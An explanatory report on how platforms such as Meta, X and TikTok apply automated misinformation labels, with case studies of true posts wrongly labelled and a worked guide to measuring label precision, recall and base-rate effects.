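# Wrong misinformation labels from automated systems: measuring errors, testing for group bias, and building appeal and recovery

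## How automated misinformation labels are made

A misinformation label is a notice on a social media post warning readers that the post is false, misleading or missing context. *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2022) cites figures showing that Facebook reportedly labelled 180 million messages during the 2020 US election season and Twitter labelled 300,000. Human reviewers could not read posts at that rate, so software selects most of the posts that get labelled, and it sometimes selects a true one. A false label is a label on a post that does not make the false claim attributed to it.

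Automated misinformation labels are made in several ways. A program may judge a post without human review. More often, a person judges one post and software applies that judgement to other posts the person has never seen, or volunteers vote on a warning that a program drafted. The difference matters when a label is wrong, because the correction has to start with the person or program that made the judgement.

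### What comes with a label

A misinformation notice often comes with stronger measures against the post. Outside the United States, Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, works with independent fact-checking organisations, whose staff rate posts as False, Altered, Partly False, Missing Context, Satire or True. According to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, as updated in April 2025, a post rated False or Altered gets a notice and a steep demotion, meaning that Meta shows it to far fewer people without removing it, while a post rated Partly False gets a notice and a milder demotion. For Missing Context, Meta generally adds a notice without demoting the post, according to its *Fact-Checked Misinformation*, but still keeps the post out of recommendations and advertisements.

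People who try to share one of these posts see a pop-up with the fact-checkers' article. Users in EU countries cancelled between 53% and 66% of such shares in the first half of 2025, according to *The Great Retreat*, a white paper from the European Fact-Checking Standards Network. Some platforms also cover the post with a warning screen that readers have to tap through.

A platform may also record a strike, a violation that counts towards penalties, against the account that posted the content. According to Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content*, if an account repeatedly posts material rated False or Altered, then for 90 days Meta moves all its posts lower in other people's feeds, including the accurate ones, and stops recommending the account. Pages, groups and websites also lose the ability to advertise and earn money. Meta does not always apply these penalties. The Social Science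 Research Council's *New Report* describes an analysis of 290 Facebook pages that a fact-checker had rated ten or more times between 2020 and 2025. Some collected as many as 30 "false" ratings before Meta paused their earnings.

Meta may temporarily rank a post lower if its software suspects misinformation, while the post is still unlabeled and waiting for a fact-checker. Someone who writes a true post can therefore lose readers without any notice on the post explaining why.

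### One post, three stages

Neumann and colleagues, drawing on an earlier survey, split automated detection into three tasks done in order: deciding which claims are worth checking, retrieving evidence, and predicting a verdict. In an invented example of how these tasks connect, someone uploads a photograph of a kitchen tap with the caption "Our city's water failed its lead test in March. Typical."

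The first stage reduces the whole stream of posts, and the material surrounding them, to a much shorter list of claims to check. Software has to separate verifiable claims, such as "failed its lead test in March", from remarks such as "Typical". It also has to estimate which claims matter enough to check. Meta's signals include users flagging a post as false information and comments that express disbelief, so a few neighbours replying "no way" would move the tap photograph up the list whether or not the water was safe.

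The second stage takes the claim and retrieves documents relevant to it. For the tap photograph, these might be the water company's March results, a local news story, or an earlier fact-check of the same rumour. An earlier fact-check is the most convenient, since the system can reuse its verdict.

The third stage judges the claim against the evidence and gives a verdict of true, false or something in between, or it abstains, giving no verdict because the system is too uncertain. The platform's rules then determine whether the verdict leads to a notice, a demotion or no action. Each stage uses the previous stage's output, so if the second stage fetched last year's lead results, the third may produce a verdict that follows from them but is still wrong.

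Some systems go from post to verdict in a single step rather than in separate stages, and they may use clues other than the claim itself. Neumann and colleagues cite a list of four kinds of clue: the knowledge in the post, its writing style, the way it spreads and the credibility of its source. Only the first bears directly on whether the claim is true, while the others are features that tend to accompany false posts.

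### Classifiers

Labels arise in four main ways. The oldest to run at scale starts with a classifier, a program trained on many posts that people have already judged. It scores each new post by how closely it resembles the false ones. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) described an early version in the United States, which was trained on articles that fact-checkers had reviewed. The operator picks a threshold and decides what happens to posts that score above it. A platform could attach a label based on the score alone, in which case the classifier performs all three stages.

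Meta uses the score more cautiously. When its software predicts that a post is misinformation, Meta queues the post for fact-checkers and may demote it in the meantime, but it adds a fact-check notice only after a human has rated the post. A case from the Philippines shows the whole process, including where it stalled.

In March 2025 the authorities flew Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, to the Netherlands to face charges at the International Criminal Court. A video then appeared on Facebook that used footage of a protest in Serbia to depict a Dutch rally supporting him. The Serbian flag was visible, but somebody had added the caption "Netherland", audio of a crowd chanting "Duterte!" and a patriotic Tagalog song, "Bayan Ko". The post drew about 100,000 views. A user's complaint about a reshared copy eventually reached the Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds to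 review its moderation decisions. The board's decision, *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants*, records what Meta's systems did.

A classifier flagged the original post as possible misinformation when it went up. Meta added it to the fact-checkers' queue and temporarily lowered it in the feeds of users outside the United States, but no fact-checker reviewed it. The Oversight Board notes that posts leave the queue after seven days because they get most of their views in the first few days. Meta can mark a queued post as urgent, and during what it calls "Trending Events" it uses keyword lists from local specialists to find related posts, but it did neither for Duterte's arrest. When the Board took up the case, Meta queued the post again, but still no one rated it.

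### Matching

By then three Philippine fact-checking organisations had rated other versions of the same video False. Matching is meant for such cases. It copies a fact-checker's verdict on one post to other posts that software finds identical or similar, so a small number of human ratings can produce a very large number of labels. An EFCSN paper reports that around 25 million posts in the EU were under a Meta fact-checking label in the first half of 2025, though elsewhere it gives 35 million for Facebook alone over what it calls a similar period. Fact-checkers can have reviewed only a small fraction of those posts.

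Meta told the Board that a fact-checker who rates a post also records whether the falsehood is in the caption, the audio, the video, or the combination of media and caption. Software then copies the rating to other posts that share that element. If only the video was rated false, every post with the same or nearly the same video gets the rating, whatever its caption. A post must match both the video and the caption if the falsehood came from combining them. Meta calls a post "identical" if it shares every attribute of the original. A "near-identical" post may differ slightly in formatting or overlaid text but must make the same debunked claim.

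Meta does not let the software label looser matches, because a small change of wording can turn a false claim into a true one. A computer may score a post saying that the water failed its lead test as very similar to a post asking whether it did.

The software failed to match the Duterte video to the versions that fact-checkers had rated. Those versions contained the chanting but not "Bayan Ko", and the extra song made the audio too different. The Board thought this was a mistake, since the song didn't change what was misleading, but it acknowledged that the problem was difficult. Software that ignored differences in audio could label a post that played the same footage under a voice explaining that the rally was fake. A strict matching rule, however, lets people evade a rating by adding a song. Nobody has found a setting that avoids both errors, so the choice depends on which does more harm.

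Meta's software finds near-exact duplicates of a rated video or image and labels them automatically. To find posts that are merely similar, Meta runs each new fact-check article through matching models, which pick out posts that might make the same claim, and fact-checkers decide whether they do. So a false label on a near-identical copy usually means that the software matched badly or the original rating was wrong, whereas a false label on a similar post means that a person reviewed it and misjudged. The Board had asked for a separate queue for similar posts, and Meta replied in *Protest Footage Paired with Pro-Duterte Chants* (2025) that it already had one.

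### Language models and Community Notes

A language model fact-checker is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that judges whether a claim is true. It can handle all three stages, picking the claim out of the post, searching for evidence and writing a verdict with reasons. Without search, it can use only what it learned in training, which wouldn't include a lead test from last month. Searching gives it access to newer evidence, but only on pages it can open. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, gives "Many websites hate bots" as one practical lesson.

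DiResta's bot writes drafts for Community Notes rather than labeling posts itself. Community Notes is the fourth method, which X, formerly Twitter, made familiar. Users write short notes correcting a post or adding context, and other users rate them. A note appears on the post only when enough raters who usually disagree have found it helpful. The software identifies these raters from their past ratings. Roughly speaking, it counts only the support that doesn't come from raters who share the note's political slant, so a note that only one side finds helpful stays hidden however many votes it has.

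Only about 10% of the Community Notes written on X are ever published (Mündges, 2026, *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*). NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, studied false claims about the US midterms and found that the system had left 93.1% of them unflagged (The Straits Times, 2026, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*).

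On X, the third and fourth methods have largely merged. *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that admits an AI writer only after its drafts pass checks, including whether the links are valid and whether the text amounts to harassment. The writer's quota then depends on how often its notes succeed. To conserve raters' limited attention, other models try to pick out the posts worth a note and filter drafts before people see them. Human raters still decide which notes appear.

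Community Notes contributors on X still vote on whether to approve notes, but the text they vote on is now largely machine-written. According to a headline listed on Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*, eight AI bots write 50% of X's notes. DiResta found that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme.

### Who uses which method in late 2026

X relies on Community Notes, in the United States and abroad.

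Meta uses different systems in the United States and elsewhere. In spring 2025 it ended fact-checking in the United States and switched to its own Community Notes. It also stopped giving US accounts strikes for sharing fact-checked posts and, apart from certain hoaxes, stopped demoting those posts for people in the country. By September 2026, Community Notes had more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes in the United States. Meta still uses fact-checkers in other countries. Its *Our approach to misinformation* reports more than 90 partner organisations working in more than 60 languages, and the EFCSN finds the fact-checking programme in every EU country except Malta.

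This division may not last. On 9 September 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). The test excludes Brazil. While it runs, the public cannot see the notes and fact-checking continues. Meta wants notes to replace the fact-checkers eventually but has given no date. Its Oversight Board has asked it to keep both fact-checking and notes, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). For the EU, Meta says only that it continues to evaluate its current practices, in its *Report March 2026* (2026).

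Regulators can still press platforms to fact-check. In August 2026, under EU pressure, Meta and TikTok agreed to fact-check misinformation about Spain's border at Ceuta after a July surge there left nearly 100 people dead (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta and TikTok agree to fact-check border content after Ceuta tragedy*).

The fullest account of labeling on TikTok and YouTube comes from the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) in early 2026, though the EFCSN represents fact-checkers, who have a stake in the matter. TikTok works with fact-checkers in Europe, but it feeds their findings into its internal moderation system, where they mostly lead to removals and few visible labels. In the United States, TikTok began testing a notes system called Footnotes in 2025. YouTube told a US congressional committee in September 2025 that it would not empower fact-checkers to label content. It announced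 a test of user-written notes in 2024, but the EFCSN reports that these notes are very rarely seen.

### Counting the errors

All four methods can go wrong in two directions. A system can put a false label on an accurate post, or it can leave a false post without a label, which makes it a missed post. The Duterte video was a missed post. To count either kind, somebody needs a reference verdict for each post, meaning a judgement against which to score the label as right or wrong. Suppose that reviewers have supplied one for 10,000 posts, and that the results look like this (the numbers are invented):

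| | Labelled | Not labelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or misleading posts | 700 | 300 (missed posts) | 1,000 |
| Accurate posts | 180 (false labels) | 8,820 | 9,000 |
| Total | 880 | 9,120 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all posts that are false, here 1,000 in 10,000, or 10%. That rate is plausible. The EFCSN cites a study of posts on public-interest topics in four EU countries, which found misinformation in about 20% of posts on TikTok, 13% on Facebook and 2% on LinkedIn.

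Recall is the share of false posts that the system labels, which is 700 of 1,000, or 70%. The false positive rate is the share of accurate posts that it labels, which is 180 of 9,000, or 2%. Precision is the share of labels that are correct, which is 700 of 880, or just under 80%.

The last two figures describe the same 180 mistakes but give very different impressions. A platform could truthfully say that it mislabels only one accurate post in fifty, while a critic could truthfully say that one label in five is wrong. People who post accurate information need the first figure to judge their risk of being labeled, and readers need the second to decide whether to believe a label.

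The table also omits demotions of posts that were never labeled. Meta demoted the Duterte video based on a prediction, but the video never received a label. If it had been genuine, the demotion would have been an error too, but these figures would not have included it. An operator who wants to know how often the system harms accurate posts has to count demotions separately.

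## How true posts come to be labelled false

An operator who has counted 180 wrong labels still has to find out what caused them, because different causes need different fixes. Some of the posts may contain a photograph that the software wrongly matched to a doctored copy. Others may share a few words with a rumour, or report a real event that somebody else has lied about. A stricter rule for matching images would correct only the photograph errors.

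Most of the cases below come from Meta, but that is poor evidence that Meta makes more mistakes than its rivals. Meta's labels link to the fact-check behind them, so outsiders can often work out what went wrong. They can rarely do that when a platform removes a post or demotes it without notice.

### A doctored picture and its original

After the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, a photograph of him with his fist in the air spread widely. Someone altered a copy to make the Secret Service agents around him appear to be smiling. The altered copy correctly received a fact-check label, but Meta's software then applied the same label to the real photograph. *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses* (Kaplan, 2024) gives Meta's explanation that the software wrongly matched the two pictures because they were only "subtly (although importantly) different".

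A tighter setting on Meta's matching software might not have helped. Such software typically reduces each picture to a fingerprint, a short string of digits computed from its pattern of light and dark, and treats two pictures as the same if their fingerprints differ by less than some limit. The limit can't be zero, because people crop, compress and write over the pictures they repost. Suppose a fingerprint has 256 digits (the numbers in this example are invented). A copy of the doctored photograph with a slogan across it might differ from the rated copy in 25 places, while the genuine photograph, which differs only in a few small faces, might differ in 6, so any limit that catches the copy with the slogan also catches the genuine photograph.

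A wrong label can also spread across platforms. According to a 2024 version of Instagram's *Reducing the distribution of false information*, Meta's software automatically labels identical content on Threads, Instagram and Facebook, regardless of which one the fact-checker reviewed.

Something similar seems to have happened in November 2026 to a famous photograph from the 2018 G7 summit, in which Angela Merkel leans over a table towards Trump, who sits with his arms crossed. The picture is genuine. Snopes, a fact-checking site, had already confirmed that Jesco Denzel took it for the German government on 9 June 2018 and that Merkel's Instagram page published it. Yet Costa (2026) reports in *Meta Proved It Can Rewrite History by Marking a Real Trump Photo* that Threads labelled it "false information" for 21 hours, adding the notice to new posts of it within seconds.

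The notice referred to "a similar post reviewed by third-party fact-checkers" and linked to a 2019 article by Aos Fatos, a Brazilian fact-checking outlet. Aos Fatos had debunked an edited version that put Jair Bolsonaro, then Brazil's president, in Trump's chair, and its article explained that the original showed Trump. By evening, according to Costa, the link led only to a message that the information was unavailable, but the label stayed up for hours more before Meta removed it without comment.

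Costa writes for Crust News, a small outlet with a grievance because Threads had labelled its own post, so the 21 hours and the extent of the labelling are best treated as the outlet's claims. If the account is right, it is unclear why so many labels appeared that week, when the verdict was seven years old and the photograph even older. Perhaps Meta had loosened its matching, or reloaded an old verdict into a new system.

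An operator could catch this kind of error before any reader sees it. A fact-checker who exposes a doctored picture usually has the original, because comparing the two proves the edit. The operator can run the original through the matching software before the verdict takes effect and, if it matches, exempt that specific image. Dates can help identify mistakes after labels are applied. Merkel's page published the G7 photograph on the day Denzel took it, before anyone could have edited it, so the date alone would have shown that any label on that post was wrong.

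### A real attack and a false story about it

Overnight on 14–15 June 2026, Russia attacked Kyiv with drones and missiles, and a drone struck the cathedral roof at the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a UNESCO-listed monastery. Euronews (2026) reported that pro-Russian accounts then claimed Ukraine had staged the strike and photographers had been waiting on nearby rooftops. Their pictures of the photographers were fake. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking project, found that the pictures contained SynthID, an invisible watermark that some AI image generators add to their images.

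The news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) fact-checked three images. Two showed the supposed photographers, and the third showed the cathedral in flames at night. Metropolitan Yevstratii Zoria, a spokesman for the Orthodox Church of Ukraine, had posted the third image during the attack after someone sent it to him, and Ukrainian media republished it widely. Nobody has established where it came from. According to The Kyiv Independent's *How one questionable photo fueled confusion over Russia's attack on Kyiv Lavra*, OpenAI's detection tools found signs of the same watermark in all three images. The fire was real, but somebody had probably made or edited the third image with AI.

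Facebook and Instagram first restricted posts that contained this third picture, including one by The Kyiv Independent that Instagram flagged on 25 June. Meta's matching rules would explain these restrictions, since a rating on a picture applies regardless of the caption. But Facebook then labelled posts with authentic photographs and accurate reports of the fire, citing the same AFP check. Meta ranked the posts lower, kept them out of recommendations and in some cases cut off their earnings. In Sydney, Nataliia Shknieieva shared news of the damage and soon received a notice that her post was false, as did other Ukrainians in Australia, according to SBS's *How do social media platforms fact-check content, and is it working?* (2026).

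A Meta spokesperson told The Kyiv Independent that a "technical error" had led to the wrong ratings, and Meta removed them. This explanation puts the fault in Meta's system rather than with AFP's staff. It is fairly believable, since blaming the fact-checkers would have been more comfortable for Meta, but it does not identify which step failed. Ordinary picture matching should not link a doubtful image to different, authentic photographs of the same building. Something must have applied the verdict to more than the image itself, possibly to the subject of the posts, but that is a guess.

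The posts with the doubtful picture are harder to classify. The Kyiv Independent's post reported a real attack and did not claim that anyone had staged it, so "false information" was the wrong description. A notice limited to the possibility that the image was AI-generated would have been defensible. Any system that gives a whole post one verdict will have this problem, because a true report can come with a doubtful picture.

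Counting labels per fact-check would have exposed the problem quickly. Posts matched to one check of an image should normally look like copies, but a single AFP article was collecting posts with different photographs and text. Someone could have opened twenty of them and checked whether each claimed that Ukraine had staged the strike. Complaints were also a signal. Serhii Shumylo, a Ukrainian academic, wrote that Facebook seemed to be running a targeted operation to block reports of the bombing. Meta's explanation does not support that theory, but an operator who dismissed his complaint for that reason would have missed a real fault.

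### Words in place of claims

When Meta uses keyword lists to find posts for fact-checkers, an irrelevant match mostly wastes a fact-checker's time. Keyword matching does more harm when the software labels every match automatically.

In 2020, Twitter responded to a rumour that 5G mobile networks caused COVID-19 by attaching a notice to posts that invited readers to get the facts about the disease. Its software added the notice to posts containing words such as "5G" or "oxygen", many of which had nothing to do with the rumour. Users worked out the trigger words and posted them as a joke, to watch the notice appear. Twitter later acknowledged that some of the posts it had labelled did not link 5G to the virus.

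Keyword rules mislabel true posts mostly because many more posts contain the keywords than repeat the rumour. If a false rumour claims that a city's tap water contains lead, a rule might label every post containing both "lead" and "water". Suppose it labels 20,000 posts in a week, and only 400 repeat the rumour. The rest include posts about plumbing, reports of the official test results, and posts that use "lead" as a verb, as in "volunteers lead water rescue". The rule's recall may look excellent because it catches every version of the rumour that uses both words, but its precision is 2%, meaning that 98 of every 100 labels are wrong.

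Overall precision figures can hide a faulty keyword rule, because they combine its labels with those from more accurate methods. The operator needs to measure each keyword's precision separately, using a sample of the posts it caught. A quicker but rougher check is to see whether the labelled posts cover unrelated subjects and have only a word in common. If so, the software is labelling posts because they contain that word.

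### Debunkers taken for believers

A classifier that reads the whole post can still mislabel it if it doesn't identify what the writer is asserting. Correcting a rumour requires repeating or describing it, so a classifier may give an accurate correction as high a misinformation score as the rumour itself. Quotation and mockery cause the same problem, often without even a "not" to show the writer's view.

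In spring 2026 TikTok removed a video by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, in which one of its fact-checkers gave advice on avoiding misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. TikTok said that its automated systems had identified the violation. It rejected Full Fact's appeal without a meaningful explanation, and lifted the strike on the charity's account only after Full Fact completed a quiz about the guidelines. After Full Fact published its complaint, TikTok confirmed a moderation error and reinstated the video (Full Fact, *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?*, 2026).

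TikTok removed the video for "violent and criminal behaviour" rather than labelling it as misinformation, so the case is not an exact example of a false label. Full Fact suspects that the system reacted to keywords or themes alone, but TikTok did not confirm that. The case is still relevant because the system treated the video as harmful material, when it discussed such material to help people deal with it.

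Full Fact also questions TikTok's claim to remove 99.3% of violating content. If the figure measures recall, it covers only posts that break the rules, so it would stay at 99.3% even if TikTok also removed every fact-checker's video.

Software that matches only a picture will label posts that object to the label. In the case of the G7 photograph, the actor Wil Wheaton shared Crust News's complaint that Meta was rewriting history, and according to Costa, Threads instantly labelled his post as well.

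Debunkers are unusually easy to monitor because many of them debunk claims for a living. An operator can keep a list of accounts belonging to fact-checkers, science teachers and reporters who cover misinformation, and have a person review every label applied to their posts. The accounts are still subject to labelling, since a fact-checker can post something false. But if the system labels Full Fact for explaining a rumour, it is probably also labelling thousands of ordinary users who told their relatives not to believe it. An operator can find those users in the appeals, where many will write some version of "I was saying this is wrong".

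### A fact-check of something else

In 2021 the American magazine *Reason* published an article calling an Arizona study "junk science". The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, had cited the study in support of mask mandates in schools. The article summarised reporting by David Zweig in *The Atlantic*. Zweig had found that the researchers never checked that all the schools were open during the study period, ignored vaccination rates, and counted outbreaks instead of cases. He also wrote that masks may well help prevent the spread of COVID.

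*Facebook Said My Article Was 'False Information.'*, published in Reason, describes how Facebook blurred the image on one of the writer's articles and covered it with a false-information notice. The notice linked to a page by Science Feedback, one of Facebook's fact-checking partners, which rebutted the claim that "there's no science behind masks on kids". The writer pointed out that the article had never made that claim. A person can think a study of masks is bad and still think that masks work. Science Feedback reviewed the rating, agreed that it "was applied in error to this article", apologised and removed it.

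Neither Science Feedback nor Facebook explained how the article got the rating. A person probably linked the two, since Science Feedback accepted the error as its own and Facebook replied that its partners review content independently and handle appeals. The label on the article was false even if Science Feedback's verdict about masks was correct, and nothing in the episode shows that the verdict was wrong.

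Reason reports a similar case involving John Stossel, a video journalist. Climate Feedback, a branch of Science Feedback, said one of his videos claimed that poor management, not climate change, causes forest fires. Stossel says the video acknowledged that climate change plays a role. By his account, two of the group's editors admitted they had not watched the video, then watched it and agreed it was not misleading, but the label stayed.

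The fact-checker's form could include a simple test that applies to both disputes. Before a rating takes effect, the fact-checker would have to quote the sentence in the post, or give the time in the video, that makes the false claim. A reviewer would have found no such sentence in the Reason article. Inconsistent treatment is another clue that a label is wrong. Facebook showed no warning when the Reason writer tried to share Zweig's original article, which made the same argument.

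A fact-checker can also check the right claim but reach the wrong verdict, or reach one that later evidence overturns. The better the matching system works, the more duplicates receive that verdict. Checking whether posts match the fact-check won't reveal the problem, since they do match. The operator is more likely to notice it when unconnected people appeal against the same fact-check and repeatedly cite the same evidence.

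### A model behind the news

Meta also had a different kind of failure in the week of July 2024 when it mislabelled the Trump photograph. When people asked its chatbot, Meta AI, about the assassination attempt, it answered in a small number of cases that the attempt had not happened. Kaplan attributes the general problem to training data that predate the event. Many confused and false reports also circulate in the first hours after an attack, including, in this case, claims that nobody had tried to kill Trump.

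Meta AI was answering questions, not labelling posts, but a platform that used such a model as a fact-checker could end up labelling true posts false. Suppose someone posts the breaking news that a gunman has shot at Trump. The model has no record of the event but has been trained on many invented stories about politicians, which the post resembles. Unless its designers have trained it to distinguish claims it has no evidence for from claims that are false, it may label the post false, even when the event is major news.

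Letting the model search the web helps, but some errors will then come from the evidence it retrieves. DiResta found that many websites block bots. If reliable news sites block them and less careful ones don't, the model reads a skewed sample of the coverage. It can also find a good page and misapply it. Given a true post about the fire at the Kyiv monastery, a model might retrieve AFP's article on fake images of the monastery because it is the closest fact-check available, and repeat Meta's mistake in a different way.

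Meta first responded by programming the chatbot not to answer questions about the shooting. This abstention prevented some wrong answers, but Kaplan concedes that people reported the refusals and that Meta should have updated the responses sooner. He also understood why the episode could look like political bias. A system that refuses questions about one event but answers questions about others should explain why.

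These errors become less common as coverage accumulates, so the operator can find them by rechecking claims a day and a week later, having stored each original verdict with the time and the pages the model used. If missing coverage is the cause, verdicts that change from false to true will cluster around recent events. The operator can also check the model's written reasons. If a verdict of false rests on finding "no credible reports", or cites only pages older than the event, the model failed to find evidence for the claim rather than finding evidence against it.

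The table pairs each failure with the symptom an operator would look for and the part of the system that needs repair.

| Failure | Sign | Stage to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Software copies a verdict from a doctored picture to the original | The fact-check itself identifies the labelled picture as genuine, or the labelled post is older than the fake | Matching: test and exempt the original before the verdict goes live |
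| A verdict on a falsehood spreads to true reports of the same event | One fact-check collects posts with different pictures and text | Matching: limit the verdict to the exact claim or image |
| Keywords trigger labels directly | Labelled posts share a word but no subject | Verdict: use keywords only to select posts for checking |
| The system mistakes debunking, quotation or mockery for belief | Labels land on fact-checkers, and appeals say "I was correcting this" | Claim selection: establish what the writer asserts |
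| The fact-check covers a different claim, or is wrong | Nobody can point to the false claim in the post, or unconnected appeals cite the same evidence | Verdict: require the exact passage, and reopen the fact-check |
| A language model lacks recent or reliable evidence | Verdicts flip when the model checks again later, or cite nothing newer than the event | Evidence retrieval, with abstention when the search finds too little |

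## Measuring how often labels are wrong

When a system starts matching one fact-check to unrelated photographs, the operator knows where to look for wrong labels but not how many there are. To count them, the operator needs a reference verdict, which is the judgement that decides whether a label was right, and a representative sample of posts. The verdict comes first because a change in how reviewers judge posts can change the measured error rate as much as a change in the software.

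### Fixing the reference verdict

Fact-checking organisations often decide verdicts as a group. At PolitiFact, which rates statements by US politicians on a six-level scale, reporters and editors settle the rating by consensus. At Australia's RMIT ABC Fact Check, three experts do the checking and the whole team decides, according to *In Crowd Veritas* (2025). A platform with several thousand posts to check can have two people judge each post separately and a third settle disagreements, since it can't hold an editorial meeting for every post.

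The reviewers shouldn't know whether a post has a label, since seeing a "False information" notice makes them more likely to agree with it. They also need evidence beyond the fact-check that produced the label. Otherwise, if the fact-check is wrong, the label will be counted as correct on every copy of the post.

Each verdict on a label should include the date of the evidence used, because later evidence can change the verdict. Suppose a platform labels a post in March for claiming that the city's water failed a lead test, because the only published result is a pass. In April the water company admits that the published result was wrong. The label was defensible given the evidence in March, but the April evidence shows it was false. The operator should record both verdicts. The March verdict measures how well the system used the available evidence, and the April verdict helps the operator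 check whether readers are still seeing a label that should be removed.

Standards can change as well as facts. Yee (2025), in *The Limits of Machine Learning Models of Misinformation*, argues that communities change their minds over time about what counts as misinformation, so a model trained on old judgements gradually stops matching current ones. Yee thinks a larger fixed collection of examples is not enough and prefers to keep drawing new ones. The same reasoning applies to the posts an operator uses to measure errors.

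Reviewers need written rules for posts that aren't simply true or false. A "False" label on an opinion with no checkable claim is always wrong. If a post combines a claim with a remark, reviewers judge only the claim. A "False" label on satire is wrong if the post is obviously a joke, but not if it is a screenshot that presents the joke as news.

The result depends most on how partly true posts are counted. Reviewers might examine 100 labels and find 60 on false posts, 25 on posts that mix true and false claims, and 15 on accurate posts. Precision, the share of labels that were deserved, would be 60% if the mixed posts count as mistakes and 85% if they don't. A better rule is to check whether each post deserved the specific label it received. Meta demotes posts labeled "False" much more steeply than posts labeled "Partly False", so a "False" label on a mixed post is too severe, and the operator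 can count such errors separately.

### How far fact-checkers agree

Professional fact-checkers seldom contradict one another outright. *FACTors* (2025) describes an earlier study that found 749 claims that more than one organisation had checked. The verdicts differed on 228, but after the researchers allowed for the organisations' different rating scales, only one real conflict remained. This suggests that fact-checkers agree on clear cases, but it probably overstates agreement in general, since they choose which claims to check and have good reason to choose ones they can settle.

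Volunteers agree less. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) compared note writers' verdicts on whether a post was misleading, using Twitter posts that had attracted several Community Notes. On average, 83.1% of the verdicts on a post matched the majority. Because there were only two possible verdicts, at least half would always match, so the figure reflects weaker agreement than it might suggest.

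Experts also disagree more often when somebody else picks the claims they judge. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, experts checking factual claims reached an agreement score of 0.39, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers had their most senior fact-checkers settle the final verdicts. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025) gave five medical experts the same five claims and the same research abstracts. Agreement stayed low even after several rounds of improvements to the task. In 20 of the 25 judgements, the expert found no relevant evidence among the abstracts, and for three of the claims all five experts independently found none.

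Reviewers therefore need a "cannot tell" option, and the operator should report how often they use it. If 240 of 400 labels were right, 120 were wrong and reviewers couldn't decide on 40, then precision is between 60% and 70%. Making reviewers decide on those 40 would produce a single figure without adding any information.

The reference verdict can also be wrong, and NewsBench shows how much this can matter. An AI model judged the same claims as the experts. It was more reliable when it confirmed a claim than when it called one false, and it seemed to reject too many valid claims. A senior fact-checker then reviewed over 200 claims that the model had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of these cases, the model was right or the claim was ambiguous or flawed. For example, one claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Including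 the claims that both the model and the experts had called false, about 85% of the model's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible.

Labels that reviewers first judge wrong are worth checking again, but reviewers should also recheck a random sample of the labels they first accepted. If they recheck just the apparent errors, the measured error rate can only fall, because some of those labels will turn out to be correct and no new errors can be found.

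### What goes wrong in published tests

All this judging is expensive, but there are good reasons not to rely on an accuracy figure from a vendor or a research paper instead. *SoK* (Xiao and Mayer, 2025), presented at the USENIX Security conference, surveyed 248 papers on automated misinformation detection. About 70% of the papers that reported performance claimed over 80% accuracy on at least one task. But fewer than 10% of the surveyed methods were tested on data that was current at the time, and fewer than 5% were tested in real time.

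Many of the datasets are old. About half of the papers on checking individual claims relied on PolitiFact's verdicts or on LIAR, a collection of PolitiFact statements published in 2017. The datasets also use incompatible scales. PolitiFact has six ratings, the FEVER dataset has three, and the celebrity-news checker GossipCop had eleven. Researchers who want a true-or-false answer must decide how to classify ratings such as "half-true".

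Some datasets include information that reveals the correct label, a fault researchers call leakage. Several include scores for how credible each speaker is, so a program can do well by learning who tends to get bad ratings, without examining what the person said. In one study of news websites, every genuine site in the training data was still active, but only 34% of the misinformation sites were, so a program could have scored well by recognising dead websites.

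More fundamentally, few of the methods check facts. Every method in the survey that classifies whole articles relies instead on clues such as emotional language, writing style or topic. Xiao and Mayer show the consequence by rerunning a program that Nasir and colleagues published in 2021. On its own test set of 45,000 articles, half true and half false, it was 99.5% accurate. But all the true articles came from Reuters, so the program may have learned to recognise Reuters' house style.

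Xiao and Mayer collected 100 recent true articles from Reuters and 100 from The New York Times. Accuracy fell to 73% on the Reuters articles and 67% on the Times articles. They then made half of the articles in each group false by changing names and statistics and negating verbs, without changing the style. Accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

The survey covers English-language text and mostly leaves out language models, so its scores are a poor guide to what a current model can do. A model that searches the web could catch many of those altered names and statistics. But tests of such a model can also leak the answers. If the test claims are old, the model may have read the published fact-checks during training or may find them while searching. A high score then shows only that the model can find an existing verdict. To learn how it handles a new rumour, the operator has to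 test it on claims that nobody had checked when the model gave its answer.

### The effect of the base rate

Even a carefully built test can mislead if its share of false posts differs from the live platform's. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 posts, 2% of them false. Its software labels 80% of the false posts (its recall) and wrongly labels 1% of the others (its false positive rate).

The software labels 16,000 of the 20,000 false posts. It also wrongly labels 9,800 of the 980,000 accurate posts, or 1%. Its precision is therefore 16,000 out of 25,800, or 62%, which means more than a third of its labels are wrong.

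If the base rate drops to 0.5%, perhaps because an election has passed, the software labels 4,000 of the 5,000 false posts and 9,950 of the 995,000 accurate ones, slightly more accurate posts than before. Precision falls to 29%, although the software hasn't changed. The top row of the table applies the same rates to a test set that is half false, like the one Nasir and colleagues used.

| Base rate | Right labels | Wrong labels | Precision |
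|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced test set) | 400,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 2% | 16,000 | 9,800 | 62% |
| 0.5% | 4,000 | 9,950 | 29% |

For any other case, with *b* as the base rate, the calculation is:

precision = (recall × *b*) / (recall × *b* + false positive rate × (1 − *b*))

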